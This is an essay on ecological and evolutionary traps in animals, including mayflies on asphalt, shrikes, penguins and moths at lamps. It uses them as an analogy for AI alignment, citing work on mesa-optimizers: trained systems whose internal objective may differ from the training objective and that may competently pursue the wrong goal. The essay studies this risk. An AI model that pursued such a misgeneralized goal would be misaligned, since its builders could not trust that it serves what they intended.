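# How Animals That Barely Plan Come to Act Against Their Own Fitness

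## Fitness, proxies and planning

On late-summer nights, female mayflies flying up the Danube reach a lamp-lit bridge at Tahitótfalu in northern Hungary. Many lay their eggs on its dry asphalt road, where the eggs do not hatch, instead of in the river directly below.

*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) called such roads "mayfly traps". *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) traced the behavior at Tahitótfalu to the lamps and the light that the road reflects. Many other animals that plan little or not at all also act against their own reproduction in some surroundings. Moths circle lamps, and small songbirds feed a cuckoo's chick in place of their own young. Ecologists study these cases partly because such mistakes can shrink wild populations.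 Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend, are interested because evolution selected these animals for reproductive success and their behavior can still work against it, which looks like a precedent for what might go wrong in a system shaped by training.

It is less clear what the precedent shows. A common worry is that a small mismatch grows once a system starts to optimize, searching hard for whatever scores best by its own measure. According to *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the best options by any one measure are often extreme, and two measures that used to agree tend to diverge at extremes. A mayfly does no such searching. Cases like hers may show that divergence doesn't depend on how strongly a creature optimizes, or only that divergence stays mild where optimization is weak. Losing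 every egg does not sound mild, but it happens to her at a bridge, and the same behavior serves her well over open water.

### The terms

*Fitness* is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. In practice, biologists measure it by survival and number of offspring. Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives an example based on textbook definitions. Suppose 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring. Average fitness is then 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene variant for darker wings that raises survival to 1.33% raises fitness to 4. If the two variants start out equally common, the ratio of dark to light grows by a factor of 4/3 each generation, and the dark variant makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. A fuller measure, *inclusive fitness*, also counts the copies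 of a gene that an animal helps its relatives pass on.

Whether a choice is right depends on its expected effect on fitness. A mayfly that lays her eggs in the river and loses them to a flood made the right choice but had bad luck.

A *cue* is a feature that an animal perceives and responds to. The mayfly's cue is horizontally polarized light, whose electric field vibrates in a horizontal plane. Shallow water is the main natural source of polarized light, as *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* explains, and many aquatic insects use this light to find water. Smooth, dark asphalt also reflects horizontally polarized light. When Szaz and colleagues put two lamps of equal intensity above the Danube, the horizontally polarized lamp attracted on average five to ten times as many mayflies as the unpolarized one.

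A *proxy* is a cue or an internal drive, such as hunger, that guides behavior because it correlated with fitness in past environments. *Divergence* is behavior that yields lower fitness than another option available to the animal.

### Why animals respond to cues

The standard account of why animals have proxies comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) describes organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Over many generations, heritable variants that led to more offspring replaced variants that led to fewer, and this process built mechanisms inside the animal. Those mechanisms, together with what the animal senses, cause its behavior now. Selection cannot adjust what an individual does in a particular situation. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides argue,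 we should ask what mechanism produces a taste for salt and how that mechanism fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, rather than how the salt raises her fitness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He points out that a Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, although its designer meant it for turning screws. Similarly, humans have a taste for sugar because people who liked it left more descendants when calories were scarce. The taste remains even though chocolate is now cheap.

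None of this quite explains why selection never added a desire for fitness itself. Tooby and Cosmides think such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system, though they cite biologists who take a somewhat contrary view. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give a more modest and more convincing answer, which is that pursuing fitness directly would take a lot of computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because selection has already linked such injuries to pain, a real child can avoid them without this calculation. This works as long as the proxy, here avoiding pain, stays linked to fitness.

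The mayfly could not do the calculation even in principle, because she never perceives anything that bears on whether she chose well. She dies by the morning after her flight, and her eggs lie dormant until the following April.

Selection also cannot favor one goal over another when both lead to the same behavior. Where every large surface reflecting horizontally polarized light is water, an insect that seeks water and an insect that seeks that light will lay their eggs in the same places and leave equally many descendants. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in machine learning. If two objectives lead to the same behavior throughout training, good performance in training is no evidence of which one the system has acquired.

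### Two kinds of optimization strength

"Optimization strength" can mean two things here, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments. *Selection strength* is how strongly natural selection acts on a trait across generations. *Search strength* is how many options an individual compares, and how far ahead it looks, before it acts. A mayfly's response to polarized light may be the product of very strong selection, even though the mayfly's own search strength is close to zero.

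Gwern Branwen makes a similar division in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, between a slow outer process that answers to hard facts such as death, and a fast inner process that learns quickly but may be misguided. Hubinger and colleagues go further and model the trade-off. They measure optimization power in bits, one bit for each time a process cuts the set of remaining possibilities in half. Let an outer process such as evolution have P bits to spend, in a world of N situations that each call for different behavior. It can spend them on tuning ready-made responses, and then each situation gets only a share. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a creature that does x bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets. The best x is the one that maximizes

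(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a creature capable of 20 bits of search uses 500 of them. In a world of 10 situations, pure tuning supplies 100 bits to each, while the searching creature gets 50 from tuning and 20 from search, for a total of 70, so pure tuning does better. In a world of 100 situations, pure tuning supplies 10 bits to each, while the searching creature gets 5 + 20 = 25. Varied surroundings therefore favor creatures that search. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. It does not predict which animals will plan, but it shows how tuning and search can trade off against each other.

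The question about divergence is how it depends on the strength of the animal's own search. The worry in AI alignment is likewise about what happens when the creature itself starts to search. Selection strength is a separate matter, which helps determine how fast a population can lose a response that has turned harmful. Someone who points out that mayflies lay eggs on roads even though evolution is a powerful optimizer is describing selection, not the mayfly's search.

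### From reflex to planning

Search strength comes in degrees, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's imaginary creatures provide a rough scale. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) uses them in a review of spider behavior. The "Darwinian" creature has fixed responses that evolved by natural selection. The "Skinnerian" creature finds solutions by trial and error and repeats what worked. The "Popperian" creature tests its options internally before acting. (Dennett's fourth creature, the "Gregorian", also thinks with tools such as language.) The scale runs from reflex through learned habit to planning, though Cross and colleagues expect real animals to blur the boundaries.

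The mayfly is at the reflex end. When Szaz and colleagues shone torches at the swarm, hundreds of insects gathered in the beam, followed it as it moved, and returned to the bridge-lamps once it was off. The laboratory mouse is an example of learned habit. One study that Cross and colleagues cite tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, including operant avoidance, in which an animal learns by trial and error which response wards off something unpleasant, and from then on makes that response.

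Although the mayfly barely plans, some invertebrates do plan, as mammals do. One is the jumping spider *Portia*, which hunts other spiders. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which a *Portia* on top of a tower could see two boxes, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. Each box had its own raised walkway. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from them across a platform, and pick the right walkway, with water all around to discourage shortcuts. Once it had left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes so that it could not steer by sight of the lures. Each spider had one trial and no training. Of those that chose a walkway, 251 took the correct one and 15 the wrong one.

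*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, a review of how different animals hold information in mind, reports a similar test on 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider. Every species chose correctly significantly more often than expected by chance. Dogs, cats, turtles and octopuses typically make repeated failed attempts to go straight at food behind a transparent barrier before they go around it. The comparison is loose because the barrier tests had a different design and purpose, but since a jumping spider's brain would fit on a pinhead, it is enough to show that brain size is a poor guide to planning ability.

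*Portia*'s planning also appears to be innate, so an animal can plan a route without first learning anything about it. The box that the spiders planned routes to had held only lures. Searching over routes improves the route without changing the cue the animal used to choose its destination.

### Evolution as the outer optimizer

The best-known comparison between animals and trained machines is in a paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through options, such as possible outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on this internal process, not on what the behavior achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the optimizing. In machine learning, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network is an optimizer,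 which they call the *base optimizer*. Most networks it produces may be closer to bottle caps, but training could also produce a network that runs its own search, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. Its internal objective may differ from the one its builders used in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an example of a base optimizer, with inclusive fitness as the objective. It describes plants as not trying to achieve anything and merely carrying out rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. Humans are different because their brains search. People can do things with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers, and they can decide to have no children, since few of them care how common their genes are in the population. The paper says the analogy probably would not survive intense scrutiny, and offers it as an "evocative analogy" and,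 to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen.

Animals with nervous systems get only a brief mention, as creatures that do some optimizing of their own and so behave in more complex ways than plants. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds a little about these animals. In its account, evolution first installed behaviors directly, such as mating with anything that has a red dot on its back, and later installed drives like hunger and lust, leaving animals to work out how to satisfy them.

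The animals between plants and humans deserve more attention, because comparing plants with humans changes too many things at once. Humans search much harder than plants do, and they also live in surroundings they have rebuilt, which now include contraception and ice cream. If people have fewer children than they could, the cause might be the searching or the new surroundings, and comparing only two cases cannot show which. The mayfly at the bridge helps separate these causes because it meets new surroundings with hardly any search. If divergence requires search, the mayfly should not end up on the road. If search is not required but makes divergence worse, losses should tend to grow along the scale from reflex to planning, at least among animals whose surroundings have changed by a similar amount.

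### Three questions for every case

A case counts as divergence only if a better option was physically available to the animal, whether or not the animal could have recognized it. An animal that settles in poor habitat when all the habitat is poor has done as well as it could, so its case is one of hardship rather than divergence. The mayflies clearly meet this condition, since large swarms formed only over the parts of the bridge directly above the water.

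An animal that acts against its own fitness may be competently serving the wrong end, or its control may have failed. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may still go to the doors, navigate skillfully to the red objects, or fail to generalize at all. People worry about the second outcome in AI because a capable system with the wrong aim poses a different danger from a system that breaks down. The egg-laying mayflies resemble the agent that pursues red objects. They laid most densely where the polarized reflection was strongest, right under the lamps, and avoided the concrete pylons, the railings and the dimmer asphalt in between. A moth circling a lamp is harder to classify, because its steering may have broken down.

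The behavior may also still follow the best rule available overall. One bad outcome is weak evidence against a rule that operates on thousands of other occasions, and any replacement would have drawbacks of its own. A songbird that threw out every odd-looking chick would escape some cuckoos but would sometimes throw out its own young. When an apparent mistake comes from the best rule available, given these drawbacks, biologists call it *evolutionary equilibrium*. The rival explanation is *evolutionary lag*, in which a better response would increase fitness but has not yet evolved. In an equilibrium case, the animal does act against its fitness on that occasion, since a better option was there, but no available change of rule would improve its prospects overall. Either explanation could apply to the mayfly. Her adult life lasts a few hours, and along a river with few bridges, choosing a surface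 more slowly and carefully might lose more eggs than the roads do. Beside a lit bridge, lag is probably the better explanation.

### Is fitness the target of selection?

Sotala objects to the analogy's starting point, the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Sotala argues that this shorthand is misleading because selection favors particular traits, and which traits it favors changes over time. In England's sooty industrial cities, birds found light-colored peppered moths more easily, so dark moths spread. When the air cleared, light moths returned. In bacteria, the favored traits can cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote wipes out its rivals. The toxin is then wasted energy and disappears, and the antidote follows for the same reason, after which making the toxin is an advantage again. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait at a given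 time.

In Sotala's calculation, a breeder prefers pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two "light" gene copies, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder mates all of the first group, three quarters of the mixed group and half of the dark group, and each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder is selecting for paleness rather than optimizing for fitness, and the two fitness values measure how much the breeding favored paleness. The values would be the same if birds did the selecting instead. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper in the philosophy of biology, gives some support to treating fitness as a measure in this way. It examines four definitions of fitness and concludes that under each of them fitness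 can measure the intensity of selection.

Sotala draws a hopeful conclusion from this, suggesting that drives, if anything, carry over rather well into new conditions. Selection gave humans many desires, including desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and humans mostly still have those desires. In one 2022 study, only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children.

A commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of the biology but rejects the moral. The commenter argues that a breeder's taste determines which traits are fit, whereas with the birds, a color spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. Survival and reproduction are therefore better candidates than any color for what the process optimizes in the wild. The commenter is willing to concede this point, because the worry requires only drives that persist while their consequences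 change, not a single fixed target. In reply, Sotala accepts the weaker claim that a behavior, once built, continues even when it no longer serves its original purpose. But Sotala sees no support in the human record for the stronger claim that behavior will by default move so far from its original purpose that it becomes unrecognizable.

The mayfly fits Sotala's description of selection very well. Selection favored laying eggs where light is horizontally polarized, and she does exactly that, but she still loses the eggs. Divergence compares the outcomes of two options and uses fitness only to measure them, so neither evolution nor the animal needs to have aimed at fitness. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the animal cases or the weak claim that rests on them. The strong claim is about distance, so testing it on animals requires measuring how much fitness they lose.

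## Ecological traps: preferring the worse habitat

An animal usually has to choose where to live before it can find out how well it will do there. Male red-backed shrikes reach Belgium from southern Africa between late April and late May and claim territories. How many chicks they raise depends on the insects they can catch weeks later, and on whether a crow or jay robs the nest. They can't observe either when they choose. Trying several places would hardly help, because the season is only long enough for one brood, plus a replacement if the first fails. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* (2011), by Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues, explains that migrants like these are short of time and have to rely on indirect cues, such as the structure of the vegetation.

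*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) explains that if animals assess habitats indirectly, a habitat's attractiveness can fail to match its suitability for survival and reproduction. An animal is in an *ecological trap* when it prefers and settles in a habitat where it does worse than it would in another available one. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced the wider term *evolutionary trap*, which covers any decision based on a cue that no longer leads to the good outcome it once did, including when to migrate and what to eat.

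### How a trap forms

Robertson and Hutto's model uses two quantities for each habitat. Attractiveness is how likely an animal is to settle there, given the cues. Quality is how well the animal survives and reproduces there. A change to a habitat can create a trap by raising its attractiveness, lowering its quality, or both.

Robertson and Hutto give the example of a bird that judges habitat by shrub density. They give no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Habitat X has 10 shrubs per hectare, and a pair there raises one fledgling a year. Habitat Y has 40 shrubs per hectare, and a pair there raises three. Birds that are free to choose settle in Y. A restoration program then plants shrubs in X until it also has 40 per hectare, but the new shrubs bring no extra food, so a pair there still raises only one fledgling. The birds now see no difference between the two habitats. Half of them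 settle in each, and the average falls from 3 fledglings per pair to (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Robertson and Hutto call this an *equal-preference trap*.

Suppose the program keeps planting until X has 60 shrubs per hectare. X is now a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that attracts the birds more strongly than any natural habitat. All the birds choose X, leaving Y empty, and the average falls to 1. This is a *severe trap*. The land hasn't become any worse in either case, and the birds lose one or two fledglings a year only because the cue has changed.

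A fall in habitat quality can do similar damage. Robertson and Hutto imagine an insect-eating bird that settles where the leaves are fresh and green. If forest managers spray insecticide on part of a wood, the sprayed part looks the same as the rest in spring but will have few insects later in the season, which creates an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look even fresher, the birds will prefer the sprayed part, and the trap is severe.

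In the spraying example, the two patches started out equally good and looked equally good. If the damaged habitat used to be the best one around, a fall in quality can create a severe trap without any change in the cues. Suppose, using the invented numbers from before the planting, that a disease kills most of the insects in Y, so a pair there raises only half a fledgling on average. A pair in X, with its 10 shrubs per hectare, still raises one. The birds keep choosing Y and raise half as many fledglings as they would in X.

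Most traps probably follow a recent, sudden change, but Robertson and Hutto don't make that part of the definition. A trap that covers a small part of the available habitat puts little selection pressure on the population, so it could last a long time.

### What it takes to prove one

To show that a habitat is a trap, a researcher has to measure animals' preferences as well as their fitness. Robertson and Hutto set three criteria. Individuals must prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally. A reasonable measure of fitness must differ between the habitats. And fitness must be lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of two equally preferred habitats, than in another available habitat.

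Preference is hard to measure because the more crowded habitat isn't always the preferred one, as many ecologists had assumed it was. If dominant birds hold the best territories and drive the others out, the others may crowd into poor habitat that none of them would have chosen. Robertson and Hutto use a definition of preference as the likelihood that an animal chooses an option when others are also available, so researchers have to observe the choice or infer it from its effects. Migrants should fill the preferred habitat first, dominant individuals should be especially common there, and residents should be more likely to return to it. Numbers there should also vary less from year to year, since animals spill over into less preferred habitat only when the population is large. Experiments that offer the options side by side are more reliable than any of these signs, although a laboratory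 can't reproduce everything an animal faces in the field.

Robertson and Hutto applied the criteria to 45 papers that claimed to have found an ecological trap or that other authors had cited as examples. Eighteen relied on density. Five measured how often predators robbed artificial nests, which researchers had placed in sites no bird had chosen. Only eight papers contained a reasonable measure of preference, and three of those failed on other grounds. In one of those three, female goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites nearer the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable harm.

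Five papers passed. Three of them, which had replicated their study plots or trials, counted as strong evidence:

- Mayflies laid their eggs on asphalt.
- Dragonflies flew to pools of crude or waste oil, even with suitable water nearby, and died there.
- Indigo buntings, which are songbirds that like forest edges, preferred experimental clearings with a lot of edge. Older males held these clearings and came back to them more faithfully, but birds there raised fewer young, presumably because edges attract predators too.

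The other two papers, on blackcaps and chestnut-collared longspurs, had no replication. Blackcaps settled first in plantations of black locust, an exotic tree, and lost more nests to predators there than in natural floodplain forest. Longspurs arrived equally early in patches of native and exotic plants, but in the exotic patches their chicks grew more slowly and fewer nests succeeded.

Five out of 45 is not an estimate of how common traps are, because many of the studies that failed had never set out to test for one, and some of their habitats may well be traps. Robertson and Hutto conclude that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

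The shrikes show how much work a proper test takes. They have long bred in Belgian farmland with scattered bushes, and in recent decades they have also moved into clearings cut in spruce plantations. Over three springs, Hollander and colleagues repeatedly visited 118 possible territories to see which filled first. Males settled in the clearings on average more than three days earlier than in farmland. They also had longer wings, which are associated with age and perhaps with dominance. But nests in farmland succeeded more often and held about half a nestling more on average, and the nestlings were in better condition. These differences held in all three years, so one unusual season can't explain them. Earlier work, based on where the birds lived and how many there were, had suggested that the clearings were good habitat.

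Hollander and colleagues did not measure adult survival, which could in principle be high enough in the clearings to make up for the smaller broods. They also don't know which cue attracts the birds. They suggest that the clearings resemble the gaps that storms and fires once made in natural forest, where shrikes may have lived before there were farms.

Some more recent studies still lack strong evidence of preference. Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological traps*, put up 132 nest boxes for great tits in Latvian pine forest, some of it stripped of needles by sawfly larvae. The tits took 34 of the 72 boxes in the damaged forest and 31 of the 60 in healthy forest. In healthy forest 58.6% of them laid a second clutch, but none did in the damaged forest. The share of chicks that fledged was also lower where more trees had died. The tits clearly bred less successfully in the damaged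 forest, but the only evidence that they preferred the two habitats equally is that they occupied similar shares of the boxes, which is close to the density measure that Robertson and Hutto reject. Nearly half the boxes in the healthy forest stayed empty, so a shortage of boxes didn't push the tits into the damaged part, though territorial neighbors might have.

A preference for polluted habitat is a trap only if it does harm. In *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* (2019), Hale, Colombo and colleagues let female midges lay their eggs in dishes of water from four urban wetlands. The midges preferred water from the wetlands with more metal pollution, but their eggs and larvae survived as well there as in the less polluted water. In another experiment, the midges partly avoided saltier water but still laid some eggs in it, and fewer of those eggs hatched. Partial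 avoidance does not meet Robertson and Hutto's first criterion, although Hale and colleagues think the midges could still be trapped, depending on how much the available waters differ in saltiness.

### What later reviews added

Since 2006, researchers have looked for traps in more kinds of animals and more kinds of decisions. Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih reviewed evolutionary traps in general in 2013. A National Geographic article about their review (2013) described such mistakes as surprisingly common when animals come into contact with humans, and gave the example of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Hale and Swearer reviewed the evidence on habitat choice in *Ecological traps* (2016) and proposed better methods for studying it. Robertson and Chalfoun, in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016), called traps "increasingly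 common" but noted that the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind them remained poorly understood. Any increase may be partly due to more researchers looking for traps.

*What do we know (and need to know)*, a systematic review and meta-analysis from 2021, places urban habitats on a spectrum from safe habitats to traps. Animals like both at least as much as the alternatives, but only traps reduce their fitness. A park full of birds could be either, so density is an unreliable guide to habitat quality in cities too. Much less is known about traps in the sea. Swearer, Morris and colleagues note in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that marine scientists have given traps little attention, although evidence from land is growing.

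In 2019, Hale and colleagues still described insects that mistake artificial surfaces for water as perhaps the most compelling examples of ecological traps.

### Mayflies and polarized light

Kriska and colleagues experimented beside a mountain creek near Budapest, where an asphalt road runs within a few meters of the water. They laid sheets of different materials on the road, each one meter by two, and counted the mayflies that landed on a patch 10 centimeters square in 30 seconds. On the evening of May 23, 1996, they made fourteen counts for one species. In total, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminum foil. At the peak of the swarm, 166 landed on the black plastic in a single count.

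They also measured how bright each surface was and how strongly it polarized the light it reflected. The table combines these measurements with what they saw over several evenings.

| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarization | Mayflies attracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Very many |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Many, mostly on smooth, dark patches |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few |
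| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Almost none |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | Almost none |
| Aluminum foil | 100 | 3% | Almost none |

The mayflies were more attracted to surfaces that reflected more strongly polarized light, and the attraction seems to begin somewhere between 9% and 15% polarization. The direction of polarization matters as well. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, and no swarm formed beside it. Brightness can't explain the mayflies' choices, because they ignored both the brightest surfaces and the matt black cloth, which was about as dark as the black plastic. The sheets were equally warm, so temperature can't explain the choices either.

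A road can match the cue, horizontally polarized light, better than a creek does. Light that reflects off the surface of water is horizontally polarized, but some light enters the water and comes back out vertically polarized, which weakens the overall horizontal polarization. Asphalt absorbs the light that enters it, so only the horizontally polarized reflection remains. Ripples also scatter the creek's reflection, and trees shade much of its surface. According to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, natural waters polarize 30% to 70% of the light they reflect, while artificial surfaces commonly polarize 80% to 99%. The value for dry asphalt in the table is lower because the camera was pointed at a shallower angle than the one at which asphalt polarizes light most strongly.

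Robertson and Hutto class this case as a severe trap, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Kriska and colleagues never directly compared the road with the creek. They placed all their test sheets on the road, and after mating, females laid eggs on the water as well as on the asphalt. The experiments show that strong horizontal polarization attracts mayflies, and the measurements make it likely that a smooth road attracts them more than a shaded creek. But even if females had no preference between the two, many eggs would be lost, since one female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000. The number of insects involved can also be very large. Szaz and colleagues cite earlier reports of 1.5 million mayflies on a lit road surface in one night, in a layer a centimeter thick.

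The mayflies steer accurately to the road. When the researchers slowly moved the black plastic, the swarm followed it. When they netted mayflies above the plastic and released them on one of the other surfaces, the insects flew back. Mayflies released on a second sheet of black plastic started breeding again, so the netting hadn't put them off. Females that reached the edge of a dark patch of asphalt turned around and crossed it again, as if staying over water. After the evening's breeding, the mayflies settled on cloth, foil and plastic alike to rest, which suggests that polarization guides them only while they breed. They lack a second check. Some water insects land on a surface, find it unsuitable and leave, but Kriska and colleagues never saw these mayflies do so.

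Dragonflies make similar mistakes. *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators*, a review of dragonfly vision, describes two species gathering over Swiss strawberry fields covered in black plastic, where they tried to lay eggs. Pairs of another species laid eggs on the metallic-green hood of a parked car.

Not every dragonfly is drawn to polarized light, however. For *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, researchers set out four trays at each of 20 waterside sites in western Mexico. Two of the trays polarized light strongly and two weakly, and one of each kind held water. Only some of the species at each locality were attracted to the strongly polarizing trays, while others favored water or color. This counts against the idea that any insect sensitive to polarized light will be drawn to polarizing surfaces such as cars. But the researchers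 recorded 130 males and only 6 females, and they observed perching, patrolling and fighting, so the test does not show where females would have laid their eggs.

### Penguins and the missing fish

Asphalt is a new surface that happens to produce a cue animals already followed. Young African penguins follow the same cues as ever, but those cues now lead them to places where the fish have largely gone.

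Cold water that is rich in chlorophyll, the green pigment of plankton, used to be a reliable sign of fish off southwestern Africa. The plankton feeds small animals, which attract sardines and anchovies. Then the sardines off Namibia collapsed because of overfishing, and jellyfish and gobies, which contain less energy, took their place. Off South Africa, fishing and changes in temperature and salinity shifted the spawning sardines and anchovies eastward, while the plankton stayed where it was.

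For *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap* (2017), Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues attached satellite transmitters to 54 young African penguins from eight colonies between 2011 and 2013. Together, these colonies hold about 87% of the world's African penguins. The young birds favored water of about 14.5 to 17.5°C with around 11 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic meter. They may find this water partly by smelling dimethyl sulfide, which plankton gives off when small animals graze on it. They probably don't find it by imitating experienced birds, since adults feed in different areas and keep juveniles out of their groups.

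For the first few months, the young penguins from South African colonies fed where young anchovies were plentiful. As winter went on, the anchovies moved south to spawn around Cape Agulhas, the southern tip of Africa. The penguins didn't follow, and many went north, toward waters where adult sardines used to gather in spring. In late winter and early spring, the places where the South African birds fed were more likely than chance would predict to have no adult anchovies. Of the young penguins from the three breeding regions, only those from the Eastern Cape reached dense shoals of energy-rich fish.

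The penguins weren't drifting there, either. They swam at an average of 57 centimeters per second, almost four times the speed of the currents, and their direction did not correlate with the direction of the flow. So the penguins, like the mayflies, are good at reaching the habitat they prefer. A penguin steers across thousands of square kilometers by the conditions it meets on the way. This takes far more flexibility than flying to a shiny surface, but as with *Portia*, the flexibility applies only to the route.

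The evidence for preference is good, but the evidence on fitness is less direct, because Sherley and colleagues did not compare the survival of juveniles that fed in depleted water with that of juveniles that fed elsewhere. They used survival rates from the Western Cape, where an average of 50% of juveniles survived before 2001 and about 19% afterward, when the fish had moved. A population model using these rates predicted 2,531 breeding pairs in the Western Cape in 2015. With the earlier survival rate, as if the juveniles had avoided the depleted water, it predicted 5,026. The estimate that the trap has roughly halved the number of breeding birds comes from this model and depends on how much of the fall in survival is due to where the juveniles feed. *The conservation status and population decline of the African penguin* also lists lack of prey as the main cause of the species' decline in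 South Africa, along with oil spills, disturbance, predation and habitat destruction as further causes.

Even so, other ecologists took the result seriously. Robin Hale, who had no part in the study, told Mongabay that it was the first empirical example of a trap in the ocean (*Ecological trap ensnares endangered African penguins*, 2017). Robertson told Carbon Brief that no earlier study had so clearly shown climate change creating a trap (*Climate change and fishing lay 'ecological trap' for African penguins*).

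A better option seems to have been within reach. The anchovies were around Cape Agulhas, and adult penguins head for the nearby Agulhas Bank after breeding. Juveniles that survive their first journey eventually find their way south too, according to Peek, a science journalist, although nobody yet knows how. But *Important marine areas for endangered African penguins* reports that most birds tracked from one Western Cape colony after their molt went to an area north of St Helena Bay, where sardines spawned before they moved. The cold, green water there may still attract penguins after their first trip.

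The penguins also illustrate a case that Robertson and Hutto's spraying example does not cover. The cues hadn't changed, but the juveniles still preferred the worse waters because those had once been among the best. This may be evolutionary lag in some colonies and equilibrium in others. Young penguins from the Eastern Cape still reach good feeding grounds, so there is little reason to expect a better rule to evolve there. Birds hatched farther west would probably benefit from following the anchovies south, so lag is the likelier explanation for them.

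## Insects and hatchling turtles at artificial light

Mayflies and young penguins steer well, but toward the wrong place. Three-dimensional recordings of flight suggest that most moths around a street lamp aren't heading for it, although they seem to be, and several older explanations are based on the idea that the lamp attracts them. Newly hatched sea turtles do travel toward brightness, often away from the sea.

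### The older theories

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, tested four popular explanations, which make different predictions. If insects fly to a lamp to escape, as they would to a gap in the leaves, they should fly straight to it. If heat attracts them, lamps that give off little heat should attract few insects. If glare blinds insects, their paths should be erratic and bear no regular relation to the lamp. Blinding is plausible, because an eighth of a second of white light can blind a cockroach's ocelli, the simple eyes on its head, for 15 to 20 seconds (Owens and Lewis, 2018, *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*).

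The most popular theory was that insects mistake the lamp for the moon. Some insects do steer by the night sky. Owens and Lewis give the example of yellow underwing moths, which take their bearings from the north star on moonless nights. The moon is so far away that its direction barely changes as an insect flies, so an insect that keeps it at a fixed angle travels in a straight line. A lamp is close, and its direction changes constantly. An insect that keeps a lamp at a fixed angle α from its heading follows a logarithmic spiral. Its distance from the lamp is

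r = r₀ e^(−θ cot α)

where r₀ is the starting distance and θ is the angle it has traveled around the lamp. If α is 80°, each full circuit brings the insect to a third of its previous distance. At exactly 90° it flies in a circle, and at any larger angle it spirals outward and escapes. So the theory predicts that trapped insects spiral inward, and that each one keeps the lamp on the same side of its body.

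### Losing track of which way is up

Fabian and colleagues propose that a lamp confuses an insect's sense of up and down. Most flying insects have a *dorsal light response*, a reflex that keeps the back turned toward the brightest part of the surroundings, which throughout the history of insect flight has been the sky, even at night. Small insects especially need this cue. Large dragonflies can glide, which helps them stay upright, but a fly can't, and most of its other senses measure how fast its body is rotating rather than which way is up. An insect's dangling legs may indicate which way is down while it hovers, but probably not while it maneuvers hard.

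A flying insect's wings push it in a nearly constant direction relative to its body, up through the back and slightly forward. When it tilts its back toward a lamp, the push tilts too, and the result depends on where the lamp is:

- *Orbiting.* With the lamp to one side, the insect banks toward it. The push now pulls it sideways as well as up, so it keeps turning around the lamp.
- *Stalling.* With the lamp behind, the insect pitches up, climbs steeply and loses speed until it stops making progress.
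- *Inverting.* With the lamp below, the insect flips upside down and dives toward the ground.

The researchers filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with paired high-speed cameras to reconstruct their flight paths in three dimensions. They saw all three patterns in their 477 videos. Of the 41 videos without a lamp, three showed a stall and none showed an orbit or an inversion. The insects came from ten orders, but 387 of the 448 videos counted by order showed butterflies and moths, so the field evidence is mostly about them.

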